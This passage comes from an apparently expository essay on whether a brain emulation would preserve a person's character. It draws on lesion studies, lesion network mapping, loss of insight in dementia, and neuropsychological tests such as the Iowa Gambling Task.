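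Here *k* is the region's total number of links, *k*ₛ is the number that go to network *s*, and the sum runs over all the networks. Take a region with ten links:

- If all ten go to one network, *P* = 1 − (10/10)² = 0.
- If two go to each of five networks, *P* = 1 − 5 × (2/10)² = 0.8, the highest possible score with five networks.
- If six go to one network and one goes to each of the other four, *P* = 1 − (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.6.

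Researchers call a region with a high participation coefficient a connector hub. A local hub has many links, but mostly within its own network. The coefficient does not measure how many links a region has, so a region with only five links, one to each of five networks, would also score 0.8.

A region's degree, the number of connections it has, can also be misleading. Most maps of human brain networks rely on correlated activity, and a region in a large network will correlate with many others simply because the network is large.

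### Removing hubs

Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, deleted regions one at a time from a computer model of the cortex. The model had 998 regions, with connections taken from scans of five healthy men. When they deleted regions at random, the network stayed in one piece until almost none were left. When they always deleted the region with the most connections, the network broke up only after about three quarters of the regions were gone. When they deleted the regions with the highest betweenness centrality, which measures how often a region lies on the shortest route between two others, the network broke up after 164 deletions, or 16% of the regions.

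A network can hold together and still work badly, so the team also simulated the brain's resting activity before and after local lesions. Each lesion removed 50 neighbouring regions, about 5% of the cortex. The researchers then counted how many pairs of surviving regions, out of about 450,000, had become significantly more or less correlated. These are some of the results for the right hemisphere:

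| Centre of the lesion | Pairs changed |
|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate | 26,384 |
| Superior frontal cortex | 21,448 |
| Superior temporal cortex | 11,253 |
| Motor and touch cortex | 1,851 |
| Visual cortex | 1,621 |
| Supramarginal gyrus (parietal lobe) | 830 |

All the lesions were the same size, yet the most disruptive one changed about 30 times as many pairs as the least disruptive. The number of connections in the damaged area predicted the disruption only weakly, with correlations of roughly 0.4–0.5. The amount of the default mode network that the lesion destroyed predicted it better, with correlations of 0.6–0.85. This network is most active when people are not busy with a task, and it includes the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

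Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate can become apathetic and emotionally altered, so the top of the table fits the clinical evidence. But the model doesn't simulate behaviour, so it can't show that a more disrupted brain has a more altered character. None of the right-sided lesions covered most of the orbitofrontal cortex, whose link with character is much better documented. The model also leaves out structures beneath the cortex.

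It also leaves out recovery. Tao and Rapp (2021), in *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions*, argue that simulations have mostly modelled the immediate loss of tissue, whereas the brains of stroke patients reorganise over the following months and years. This may be why findings from patients had only partly matched the simulations. The review *Whole-Brain Network Models* describes a later simulation in which inhibitory connections adjusted after a lesion and brought the neurons' firing rates back up.

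In a 2012 study, Caterina Gratton and colleagues used resting brain scans of patients with focal lesions to calculate each patient's modularity, meaning how clearly the brain divides into separate networks. Damage to connector hubs lowered modularity, even in the undamaged hemisphere, while damage to local hubs did not.

David Warren and colleagues looked at patients' abilities instead. In 2014 they reported on 30 people with long-standing lesions. Nineteen had damage to connector hubs, and the other 11 had damage to places that have many connections but were not hubs by Warren's preferred measures. The patients with hub damage had severe deficits across many kinds of thinking, while the others had narrower deficits.

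These results make it hard to explain changes of character by damage to connector hubs. A fault in a connector hub would probably impair an emulation's memory, language or reasoning as well, and its builders would notice. EVR, the accountant who kept a high IQ, looks more like someone who had lost a local hub. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex overlaps the default mode network, whose hubs are considered hubs mainly because they have many connections.

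You can't tell what a region does from its wiring statistics alone. Two local hubs could have the same degree and participation coefficient while one helps people find words and the other helps them care about their children. Builders of an emulation could use the connectome to see where a fault would spread, but they would still need evidence from patients or experiments to know whether it would affect character.

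### Mapping lesions onto networks

Lesion network mapping is based on the idea that lesions in different places can cause the same symptom by disturbing the same network. Researchers trace each patient's lesion onto a standard brain. They then use scans of healthy people at rest, often about 1,000 of them, to calculate which other regions normally rise and fall in activity together with the lesion's location. Finally, they look for regions that have such a connection with most of the lesions, for example at least 75% of them.

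In 2018 Ryan Darby and colleagues applied the method to 17 people who had begun to commit crimes after a brain lesion. No single region was damaged in all 17, but every lesion was connected to the same network, which included regions involved in moral judgment and in valuing options. The network did not include the regions most involved in cognitive control, which might help explain how someone could start breaking the law and still be able to plan. The team found a similar pattern in another 23 people, although it was less certain that their lesions had come before the crimes.

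Darby's team chose these people because they had offended, so the results don't show how many people with similar lesions never break the law. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) gives a rough idea, though only for people who had become aggressive. It sorted 61 lesions into two groups by their connections. One group, centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, had a network much like the published one for criminal behaviour and included 25 of the 30 people with reported crimes.

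The group whose lesions had the "criminal" pattern of connections was much larger than the other, so it would probably include more people with reported crimes even if the pattern had no effect. Of its 47 members, 25 (53%) had reported crimes and 22 did not, compared with 5 of the other 14 (36%) who did. With so few people in the second group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

*The origins of evil* (2022) reused Darby's 17 lesions with a different measure of connection. It used 143 brain-imaging experiments, instead of resting scans, to find which regions tend to become active with the damaged ones. The maps for different lesions overlapped by at most 29.4%, so the lesions may have less in common than Darby's result suggests.

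### The dispute over the method

In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues raised a more basic objection to lesion network mapping. They argue in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the method tends to produce much the same map whatever the symptom.

Imagine a large table with a row and a column for every region of a healthy brain, in which each entry shows how strongly two regions' activity is correlated. A lesion picks out the rows for the damaged regions, and the method adds those rows together. In symbols:

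map = Σ (*M* × *C*)

*C* is the table of connections between brain regions in healthy people, and *M* records which regions each patient's lesion covers. A symptom's map is made by adding up the rows of *C* for the damaged regions. *C* is the same for every symptom, so two maps can differ only because different rows were added. If the lesions are scattered, adding up a few dozen rows gives roughly the same map as adding up all of them, and that map only shows how well connected each region is in healthy people. With 20–25 scattered lesions, a typical number for these studies, the correlation between the two maps is more than 0.62.

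Van den Heuvel and colleagues took a published set of lesions that had disturbed patients' sense of controlling their own actions and replaced them with random locations 1,000 times. The resulting maps typically correlated at 0.84 with the map made from the real lesions. Each of 102 published maps, for conditions as different as migraine and addiction, strongly resembled 24 of the others on average. The insula, anterior cingulate and frontal cortex appeared in up to 74% of these maps.

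Because these regions turn up so often, finding the salience network on one of these maps is weak evidence that it matters to the symptom. The case for its role in character rests on other findings, such as the early damage there in frontotemporal dementia. The criticism also applies to the studies of religious belief described earlier, which used versions of the same method. The two fundamentalism maps may agree so closely partly because both were made using the same table.

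The method's developers replied that they already knew about the problem and had ways to deal with it. Aaron Boes, one of them, told The Transmitter (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*) that careful studies compare patients with a well-matched group whose maps have the same nonspecific pattern. In Askham's *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (2026), Shan Siddiqi says that he and Michael Fox reanalysed their data and again found maps specific to particular conditions. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can fix a method that draws every map from a single connectome. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who does not use the method, thinks the truth is somewhere between the two positions.

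The most useful reply so far is a stricter version of the method. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each lesion to random places 10,000 times, keeping its size and shape and the overlap between lesions. A region counted only if its connections with the real lesions were stronger than chance would produce at that region, so hubs needed stronger connections than other regions to count. Networks for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering passed this test, but none did for migraine, a mixture of lesions from ten conditions, or artificial lesions.

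This is good evidence that the method can find something real, at least for some symptoms. But van den Heuvel's team had tried a similar comparison with random lesions, and 70 of the 78 maps they could test failed it. Cui and colleagues did not test criminal behaviour, so it is still doubtful whether Darby's network is specific to crime. That doubt doesn't affect the link between ventromedial damage and character, which comes from comparing patients directly.

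The method's ability to predict the effects of a known fault in a new brain would matter most for an emulation. Askham mentions a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict people's deficits after a stroke, but Boes says his laboratory often finds that it improves predictions. Neither result concerned an emulation, and a method that predicts the effects of large strokes poorly is unlikely to do better with subtle faults.

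### How much damage a brain can absorb

Some people lose far more of the brain than EVR did and still cope well. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had each had an entire hemisphere removed in childhood to treat epilepsy. In the remaining hemisphere, the connections within each of the usual networks were about as strong as in other people, while the connections between different networks were stronger than normal in almost all six.

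These scans make it hard to believe that every small error in an emulation would be a disaster. But these patients had the operation as children, when the brain reorganises more easily, and they had no adult character to preserve. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a closer comparison, a man who had a massive stroke in adulthood, after which surgeons removed or disconnected nearly all of one hemisphere. Six years later he was "high-functioning", and all seven of the networks examined in his remaining hemisphere were more strongly connected to one another than in healthy people. However, "high-functioning" describes his abilities, and a person can function well even if his character has changed.

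Hemispherectomy is also less damaging than it looks. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) notes that social thinking normally uses matching regions in both hemispheres, so the operation leaves one of each. Among the lesion patients, the Iowa group found changes most reliably after ventromedial damage on both sides. If an emulation modelled a type of cell wrongly, the error would probably occur in both hemispheres, and neither side could make up for the other.

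Much smaller losses often go unnoticed. A silent infarct is a small area of tissue that has died from lack of blood without causing an obvious stroke. In a 2007 review, Sarah Vermeer and colleagues estimated that about 20% of healthy elderly people have at least one. Most of these people evidently continue to live as before, which is strong evidence that losing a few cubic millimetres in an arbitrary place does not usually transform a person. But "silent" only means that nobody noticed a stroke. If a man became slightly less patient at 70, his family might well attribute it to age. The damage was not always harmless either, since Vermeer's earlier research in Rotterdam found that people with silent infarcts were about twice as likely to develop dementia later.

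How fast damage develops matters as well as its size. Michel Desmurget, François Bonnetblanc and Hugues Duffau argued in 2007 that slow-growing tumours often cause surprisingly little disability, even in areas where a stroke would leave someone unable to speak or move. Because the tumour spreads over years, other regions have time to take over. This protection is limited, though. EVR's tumour was a meningioma, a type that usually grows slowly, yet his personality had already begun to change before the operation.

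Parkinson's disease is the standard example of hidden damage. Neurologists long taught that stiffness and slowness appear only after at least half of the dopamine cells in the substantia nigra have died. In 2010 Hsiao-Chun Cheng, Christina Ulane and Robert Burke estimated that when movement symptoms begin, patients have lost about 30% of the cell bodies and 50–60% of the endings through which those cells release dopamine. On either estimate, patients can lose many of these cells before their movement suffers, partly because the surviving cells release more dopamine. But these estimates concern only movement. Some patients become anxious, depressed or apathetic years before they become stiff, so a loss too small to disturb movement may still affect mood and motivation.

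These examples are strong evidence against the idea that character is fragile in general. An emulation missing a few patches of ordinary cortex might be no worse off than a healthy 70-year-old. The examples are less reassuring about faults that affect both hemispheres, because the brain often copes with damage by relying on parts that still work.

### Redundancy and degeneracy

Brains can survive damage through redundancy or degeneracy. Redundancy means having several copies of a part. If many neurons in a region carry nearly the same signal, some can die and the rest will still carry it. Degeneracy means that *different* parts can produce the same result. A reader can sound out a word letter by letter or recognise it whole, so a person with damage to one route may still be able to read by the other.

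Redundancy protects well against scattered losses, but not against an error that affects every copy. If a model misrepresented every von Economo neuron, for example, those neurons could hardly compensate for one another.

With degeneracy, behaviour can stay the same while the reason for it changes. A woman who finds a wallet might return it because she imagines how worried the owner must be. If she lost that sympathy, she might still return it because she believes that keeping it would be stealing. She would have become a different sort of person, but the difference might appear only in situations that no rule covered. Knowing the rules may not always make up for lost sympathy, since many patients with frontotemporal dementia know them and break them anyway.

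So degeneracy makes an emulation's behaviour more robust than its motives. It could also make a fault harder to find, because the emulation would act normally as long as the alternative route worked.

### Can an average error rate predict a change of character?

Suppose that a team could give its emulation a single score, such as an average error of 1% across all regions. Whether this would be a good guide to character depends on where the errors were. As a first approximation, let *eᵢ* be the size of the error in region *i*, and let *wᵢ* be how much character changes for each unit of error there. If the effects simply add up, then for *n* regions:

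total change = Σ *wᵢeᵢ* = *n* × (average *w* × average *e* + covariance of *w* and *e*)

The covariance between error size and regional sensitivity is positive when the larger errors fall in the more sensitive regions and negative when they fall in the less sensitive ones. An average error rate does not include this covariance.

Suppose a brain has 100 regions and only five affect character, each with *w* = 1. If every region has an error of 1%, the total change in character is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. If those five regions each have an error of 20% and the other 95 are perfect, the average error is still 1%, but the total change is 5 × 0.2 = 1, or 20 times as large. If the 20% errors are in five of the other regions instead, character doesn't change.

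Real brains are more complicated than this. Many regions probably affect character a little. In Parkinson's disease, the effects of cell loss on movement do not simply add up, because the brain compensates until the loss becomes too great. Such compensation makes the average error even less informative, because a 1% error spread evenly across the brain might have no effect, while the same total error concentrated in one place could be more than the brain can compensate for.

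An average error rate can therefore predict a change of character only if the errors are spread evenly or the team knows how they are distributed. A low average would rule out severe damage to the whole brain, but to judge the risk to character, the team would need separate error rates for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the salience network and the deep structures connected with them, broken down by cell type and hemisphere.

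## Do people notice that their own personality has changed?

The builders of an emulation could ask it whether it still feels like the person they scanned. Some patients could answer a question like that accurately. The schoolteacher with the orbitofrontal tumour knew that his urges were wrong, and Mr. B, who grew fond of Johnny Cash during brain stimulation, noticed the change and gave himself a new name. Many other patients sincerely deny any change, even when their relatives say that almost everything about them is different.

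### Not knowing, not admitting and not caring

On 11 June 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski told colleagues in Paris about two women who had lost the use of the left side of their bodies and did not seem to know it. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) quotes one of them as saying, "It is not as if I am paralyzed". Babinski called the condition anosognosia, from Greek words meaning "without knowledge of disease". Neurologists now use the term for unawareness of almost any deficit caused by brain disease or damage, including a change in one's own conduct.

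Babinski also met patients who knew about their paralysis but treated it as trivial. Viader recounts in *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?* that Babinski gave this indifference a separate name, anosodiaphoria. Denial is different again, because a person in denial has some awareness of the problem and resists it. Prigatano and Sherer (2020), in *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases*, regard denial after a head injury as a way of coping, and complain that most studies of self-awareness have ignored it.

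A man with anosognosia who has become cold towards his wife believes that he is as affectionate as ever. If he is instead in denial, he half knows that he isn't, and gets angry when she mentions it. If he is indifferent, he agrees that he has become cold but doesn't care.

In practice, it can be hard to tell denial from a lack of awareness. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, mentions a man who learned that he was paralysed by watching videos of himself, and was so distressed that he tried to avoid further sessions. Gainotti takes this as support for the idea that patients deny what they can't bear to know. But anyone who had just found out that half their body was paralysed would be upset, whether or not they had been in denial.

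### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure unawareness by asking the patient and someone who knows the patient well to rate the same traits. They then subtract one rating from the other:

gap = self-rating − informant rating

Suppose the cold husband and his wife both rate his warmth on a scale where the average person scores 50. He gives himself 54. She gives him 35 now and says he would have scored 55 before his illness. His self-rating is 19 points above her rating of him now, but only one point below her rating of his earlier self.

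This treats the wife's rating as the truth. If his real warmth is 45 and she rates him 35 because she is exhausted, only 9 points of the 19-point gap between their ratings are his error. If she instead rated him 55 out of loyalty, his unawareness would seem to vanish. An informant who is always ten points too harsh still measures the change correctly, because her before and after ratings are too low by the same amount. But the gap between her rating and his will be wrong, because his rating doesn't contain her error.

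Informants seem to overestimate problems in some cases and miss them in others. In *Trajectories of cognitive and perceived functional decline in people with dementia*, patients' ratings of their everyday abilities fell about as fast as their test scores over two years, while informants' ratings fell faster. Either everyday ability declined faster than the scores or the informants overestimated the decline. In *Self versus Family Ratings of the Frontal Systems Behaviour Scale*, adults who had injured their heads in childhood tended to report significant problems with self-control or planning when their relatives reported none. The patients' ratings, rather than their relatives', correlated with the patients' test results.

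### Do patients describe their old selves?

Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005), in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, tested whether patients who misjudge their own personality are describing the people they used to be. They recruited 12 people with frontotemporal dementia, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older people. Everyone rated their own current personality on eight traits. A close relative also rated each person twice, as they were now and as they had been before the illness. For the healthy group, the earlier rating described the person before retirement or five years earlier.

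Even healthy people disagreed with their relatives by about 9 points per trait, on a scale where the standard deviation in the general population is 10. The Alzheimer's patients disagreed by about 12 and the frontotemporal patients by about 18. These are the frontotemporal patients' average differences on six of the traits, where a minus sign means that they gave themselves less of the trait than the relative did:

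| Trait | Self-rating minus relative's rating of them now | Self-rating minus relative's rating of them before illness |
|---|---|---|
| Aloof | −20.7 | 1.3 |
| Outgoing | 18.8 | −2.6 |
| Cold-hearted | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Submissive | −15.4 | 1.2 |
| Warm | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| Dominant | 8.9 | −7.1 |

Rankin and colleagues conclude that the patients' self-ratings matched their past personalities better than their current ones on six of the eight traits, though the difference for dominance is too small to be sure of. The other two traits were ties. The patients seem to have kept their self-image from before the disease without updating it, and were evidently not answering at random.

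The Alzheimer's patients also gave outdated descriptions of how outgoing and submissive they were, but they rated their own coldness as accurately as healthy people rated theirs.

The frontotemporal patients' lack of insight was partly a result of how they were selected, because doctors had diagnosed them using the 1998 criteria, which required it. The criteria didn't require their self-descriptions to match their past personalities, but that match was only between group averages. If most of the patients had once had fairly ordinary personalities, anyone who chose ordinary, flattering answers would have produced similar averages. A better test would be whether a patient who had always been shy still called himself shy.

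Later work supports the idea that patients' view of themselves is outdated. In *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease*, patients with bvFTD or the semantic variant rated their own concern for others. On average, their ratings were within a quarter of a point of what informants remembered from before the illness, although individual patients varied by several points.

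### How many people lose insight?

In bvFTD the loss is severe. For *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, 15 patients and their informants rated how much the patient had changed. The median scores were:

| Kind of change | Patient | Informant |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy | 1 | 38 |
| Disinhibition | 0 | 19 |
| Poor planning and mental control | 8 | 41 |

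Patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) show little sign of insight into their apathy, even into which problems are worst. In *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates*, healthy people's ratings of their own apathy, measured for three kinds, correlated with their informants' ratings at 0.5–0.71. In bvFTD the correlations were only 0.17–0.25 and none was statistically significant, so patients' ratings were almost no guide to how apathetic their informants thought they were.

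Insight is lost less often after a head injury. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, a review by Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026), gives a rate of loss of 30–50% among people with moderate to severe injuries. It also cites estimates that 76–97% have at least some loss of awareness early on, typically in the first year. Most people improve, but they tend to recognise changes in their thinking and behaviour sooner than the emotional and social changes that matter most to character.

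Some patients keep their insight, or part of it. Temp, Kasper and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of “insight” into behavioral changes in ALS*, studied people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that mainly destroys the neurons controlling movement. Patients whose behaviour had changed mildly were aware of the change. Patients with both ALS and frontotemporal dementia recognised their apathy but not their disinhibition.

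### Why insight fails

To notice a change in yourself, you need to register what you have just done, compare it with what you believe about yourself, and revise the belief. You also have to care about the result. Brain damage could interfere with any of these.

Some researchers think patients overlook changes in their personality mainly because they don't notice their own errors. A patient who doesn't notice that his joke has offended everyone at the table has no reason to think he has become tactless. Sigala and colleagues find that self-awareness after brain injury is most consistently linked to noticing one's own errors. In an earlier review, poor executive function accompanied poor self-awareness in 12 of 15 studies. But in a trial of 98 people with head injuries, a training programme improved executive function without improving self-awareness, so the two can't depend on exactly the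 same thing.

Other patients may notice an error at the time but fail to update their view of themselves, leaving what researchers call a "petrified self". This explanation suits Alzheimer's disease, in which patients remember little of their new experiences. Sigala and colleagues point out that there is much less evidence from frontotemporal dementia and brain injury, with one study or case description for each in the review they discuss. Poor memory also can't be the whole explanation, because memory tends to survive better in bvFTD than in Alzheimer's disease, yet insight is worse, as *Mistakes, Too Few to Mention?* emphasizes.

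Loss of concern fits behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) better than loss of awareness does. *Loss of Insight and Functional Neuroimaging in Frontotemporal Dementia* suggests that many patients are indifferent to their condition rather than unaware of it. According to *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, patients may stay unmoved even when a doctor tells them directly how their behaviour has hurt their families. In a small comparison of 12 people with bvFTD and 12 with Alzheimer's disease, corrective feedback made the bvFTD patients as aware of their disorder as the Alzheimer's patients, but they remained unconcerned.

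Conversely, people can evidently be troubled by a deficit without knowing they have it. Viader's article includes a study of transient global amnesia, an attack in which people suddenly and temporarily stop forming memories. Of 36 patients who were in an attack or recovering from one, 31 did not report a memory problem when asked, and 11 of these still didn't after failing to recall a story. Yet the patients were anxious and sad, as if they sensed that something was wrong without knowing what.

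These explanations predict different responses to evidence. If the fault is in monitoring, a video of the dinner party should help, and Sigala and colleagues report that video feedback improves self-awareness after brain injury more than verbal feedback alone. If the fault is in updating, the patient should accept the evidence and then drift back to the old belief. An indifferent patient should accept the evidence but not care. The same person could easily have more than one of these faults.

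### What makes someone seem like a stranger

Relatives do notice, and they often say that the patient is no longer the same person. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) investigated which changes make them feel this way. They recruited 248 people, mostly spouses, through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had ALS, which served as a comparison because it mainly affects movement.

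Participants rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on a list of traits. Strohminger and Nichols compared the 15 traits most related to morality, such as honesty and compassion, with the 15 least related to it, such as humour and creativity. Participants also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger (from 1, not at all, to 4, all the time). The average answer was 1.4 for ALS, 2.0 for Alzheimer's disease and 2.3 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life about equally, so overall severity doesn't explain the difference.

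A statistical model then estimated the separate contribution of each kind of change. Moral change was by far the best predictor of perceived loss of identity. When moral change was one standard deviation greater and the other measures were the same, perceived loss of identity was 0.73 standard deviations greater. This standardised coefficient was 0.15 for language problems. Memory loss (−0.03) and change in the non-moral traits (−0.01) made no detectable difference.

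The result for memory is less clear among the Alzheimer's patients alone. The coefficient was 0.52 for moral change and 0.28 for memory loss. The memory coefficient was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.097), but with 114 patients and ten predictors the study could have missed a real effect. Concluding that memory loss matters less than moral change is safer than concluding that it doesn't matter.

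The study also relied on one person's opinion of each patient. A husband whose wife has become cruel may rate her morals harshly and call her a stranger because he is hurt, which would partly explain why the two answers agree. People who join support groups and finish a long survey may also be unusually troubled. Calling someone a stranger may only be a strong way of saying that they have changed a lot. *The moral self and moral duties*, a later paper on the same subject, concedes that it is hard to separate judgments that a person is less similar to their former self from judgments that they are literally someone else.

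### An emulation that feels unchanged

Patients with bvFTD show that a person can remember their own life, talk sensibly and still be badly wrong about their own character. An emulation might be wrong about its character for a simpler reason. The scan would copy the original's beliefs about themselves along with their other memories. On its first day, an emulation of a generous woman would therefore believe it was generous, whether or not it was. Even with a normal ability to observe itself, it could be wrong because it would not yet have had time to see how it behaved.

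An emulation's report that it felt unchanged would then be weak evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 emulations have an altered character, and that 80% of these say they feel unchanged, as do 95% of the faithful ones. Then 80 altered emulations and 855 faithful ones would report no change. About 8.6% of the emulations that feel unchanged would be altered, only slightly less than the 10% of all emulations. A report of feeling *different* is more informative. Only 20 altered emulations and 45 faithful ones would make it, so the chance that an emulation making it was altered would be about 31%.

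An emulation could check its first impression against records of its earlier self. Before the scan, the builders could film the original person at home, ask them to make decisions in difficult situations, and keep their letters and diaries. Afterwards they could show the emulation this material beside recordings of its own behaviour. Patients can watch old home videos too, but few have a detailed record made for this purpose. The builders could also remove the labels and ask the emulation which of the two people seemed kinder, so that it could not defend itself.

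This would work best for an emulation whose only problem was that it had not yet learned what its own personality was like. If a fault in the model affected the emulation's ability to compare the two records, it might see no difference between them. If the fault affected learning, the emulation might admit the difference but return to its old self-image within days. If it had lost its concern for other people, it might correctly identify the original as kinder but see no reason to want that kindness back.

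## Why do standard tests miss changes of character?

If builders can't rely on an emulation to notice that its character has changed, they will have to test it. Neuropsychologists have many tests for patients with brain damage, but the standard ones can miss changes of character. EVR, the accountant with ventromedial damage, did well on them while his career and two marriages failed.

### A quiet room and a clear goal

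Intelligence tests consist of tasks with right answers, such as explaining a word or copying a pattern with coloured blocks. In a memory test, the examiner may read out a story and ask the patient to retell it half an hour later. Other tests focus on executive function. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the patient sorts cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The examiner doesn't explain the rule and says only whether each choice is right. Once the patient has worked out the rule, such as sorting by colour, the examiner changes it without warning and counts how often the patient keeps following the old one. In the Trail Making Test, the patient draws a line from 1 to A to 2 to B and so on, as fast as possible.

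These tests take mental effort, but the examiner chooses the goal, clears the table, starts the clock and removes distractions. At home, a patient has to decide for himself when to pay the gas bill, and notice without being told that his wife would like him to ask about her day. In *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Tranel and colleagues mention this difference as a common explanation for why some of the patients whose everyday conduct is worst have excellent test results.

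The tests also measure what people can do when they try, whereas character has more to do with what they do unprompted. A patient needs only knowledge to explain why people should keep promises, but to keep one next Thursday he has to remember it at the right moment, care about it, and resist whatever else he feels like doing. Ryan Morgan's *Decisions Decisions Decisions* (2020) traces the term "knowing-doing dissociation" for this gap to work by Teuber in 1964. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues call much the same puzzle "Mesulam's mystery", after a researcher who described it in 1986.

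Standard tests gave some sign of trouble in about seven out of eight of the Sydney patients with bvFTD, though these people had already been ill for some years. But a doctor can't tell from a poor memory score that a patient has stopped caring about his family.

### Sending patients shopping

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, gave tasks without the usual structure of a test to three people whose head injuries had damaged the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal function.

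The Six Elements Test gives people six simple tasks and a few rules. They try to score as many points as possible in a limited time, and nobody tells them when to switch tasks. For the Multiple Errands Test, the patients went to a London shopping street with a list of things to do. They had to buy items such as a brown loaf, find out what they would need to know to send a postcard, and be in a certain place at a certain time, while spending as little money as possible.

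All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests, typically because they spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something in front of them prompted it. For example, a patient might remember to buy bread on seeing a loaf in a bakery window, but miss an appointment at a quarter past three because nothing in the street was a reminder of it.

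Three patients is a very small sample, and it is unclear whether their injuries included the ventromedial cortex. Tranel's team in Iowa therefore repeated the tests with patients whose damage they had mapped carefully. The Six Elements Test lasted 15 minutes, with the examiner watching through a one-way window. The errands consisted of 11 tasks in a shopping mall. The team counted inefficient routes and misunderstandings as errors, along with broken rules and failed tasks.

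| Group | People | Six Elements: tasks attempted | Multiple Errands: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage on both sides | 9 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Other prefrontal damage | 8 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Damage elsewhere | 17 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| No brain damage | 20 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The three groups of patients did not differ significantly in IQ, memory, or performance on the Wisconsin and Trail Making tests. In the mall, however, the ventromedial patients made more than twice as many errors as healthy people, and significantly more than patients with damage outside the frontal lobes. They did not make significantly more errors than the other prefrontal patients, and no differences on the Six Elements Test were significant.

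The mall test revealed a problem that the office tests had missed, at least on average. It would be much less useful for judging one patient, since healthy people also made three or four errors each. Tranel and colleagues doubted that either test was worth the time in an ordinary clinic. They also found that Wisconsin and Trail Making scores accounted for roughly 20–35% of the variation in some of the results, so the office tests measured some of the same things. IQ and memory scores did not reliably predict the results.

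Both tests mostly measure whether someone can organise themselves and follow through. That is part of self-control, and it describes EVR's trouble rather well. But the tests have little to do with kindness, so a man who no longer loved his children could still do well on them.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara and other researchers in Iowa designed a card game to measure how ventromedial patients make risky decisions. The player starts with four decks of cards and a loan of $2,000 in play money, and tries to finish with as much money as possible. Every card wins some money, but some also carry a penalty, and the player can't tell in advance which ones. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this.

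Two of the decks pay $100 a card, but over ten cards their penalties add up to $1,250. The other two pay only $50 a card, with penalties of $250 over ten cards. The average results per card are therefore:

High-paying decks: 100 − 1,250/10 = −$25

Low-paying decks: 50 − 250/10 = +$25

Most healthy players gradually move to the low-paying decks. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which they also measured how much players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more just before they took a card from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, while they still seemed unable to say which ones were bad. Patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat in anticipation and kept choosing badly, including several who had worked out which decks were bad.

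Bechara's team explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, according to which past experience attaches emotional signals, often felt in the body, to the options a person is considering. These signals steer people away from bad choices. A patient without them may know a choice is bad but feel nothing holding him back.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The original researchers had asked open questions, such as what players knew about the game. Maia and McClelland instead asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the one they would pick if they had to stay with it, first after 20 cards and then after every ten. At every check, most students could identify one of the two decks that had given them the best results so far. Students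 who played well nearly always had enough conscious knowledge to account for it, so unconscious feelings weren't needed as an explanation.

This doesn't explain why the patients played badly. Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients might find it hard to abandon a choice that used to pay off. The bad decks look good at first, and one of them pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, a loss of $1,250. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this idea by shuffling the cards so that the bad decks no longer had a good start, and ventromedial patients then played about as well as healthy people. This is strong evidence that the order of the cards matters, and it suggests that the game measures something narrower than a general disregard for consequences.

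In their reply, Bechara and colleagues argue that giving up an old choice itself requires an emotional signal to stop. They add that many ventromedial patients do very well on the Wisconsin test, which requires them to give up an old rule. The patients also left a bad deck after a loss, as healthy people do, but went back to it sooner and more often. Both sides agree that a patient can know the right choice and not make it. Healthy people can do this too. Maia and McClelland's students showed knowledge of the good choices more reliably than they made them, perhaps because some were exploring or enjoyed the risk.

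### Would the same person get the same score twice?

To compare an emulation with its original, a tester needs a score that stays fairly steady in someone who hasn't changed. The gambling task does badly by this standard. In *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task*, Sullivan-Toole, Haines and colleagues (2022) tested 50 students, nearly all of them twice, a month apart. The usual score, the proportion of cards from good decks, correlated at only 0.37 between the two sessions. Earlier studies with gaps of two to three weeks had found correlations of 0.27–0.35. In *Reliability and validity of neurobehavioral function on the Psychology Experimental Building Language*, the correlation was not statistically significant on the more cautious of two measures.

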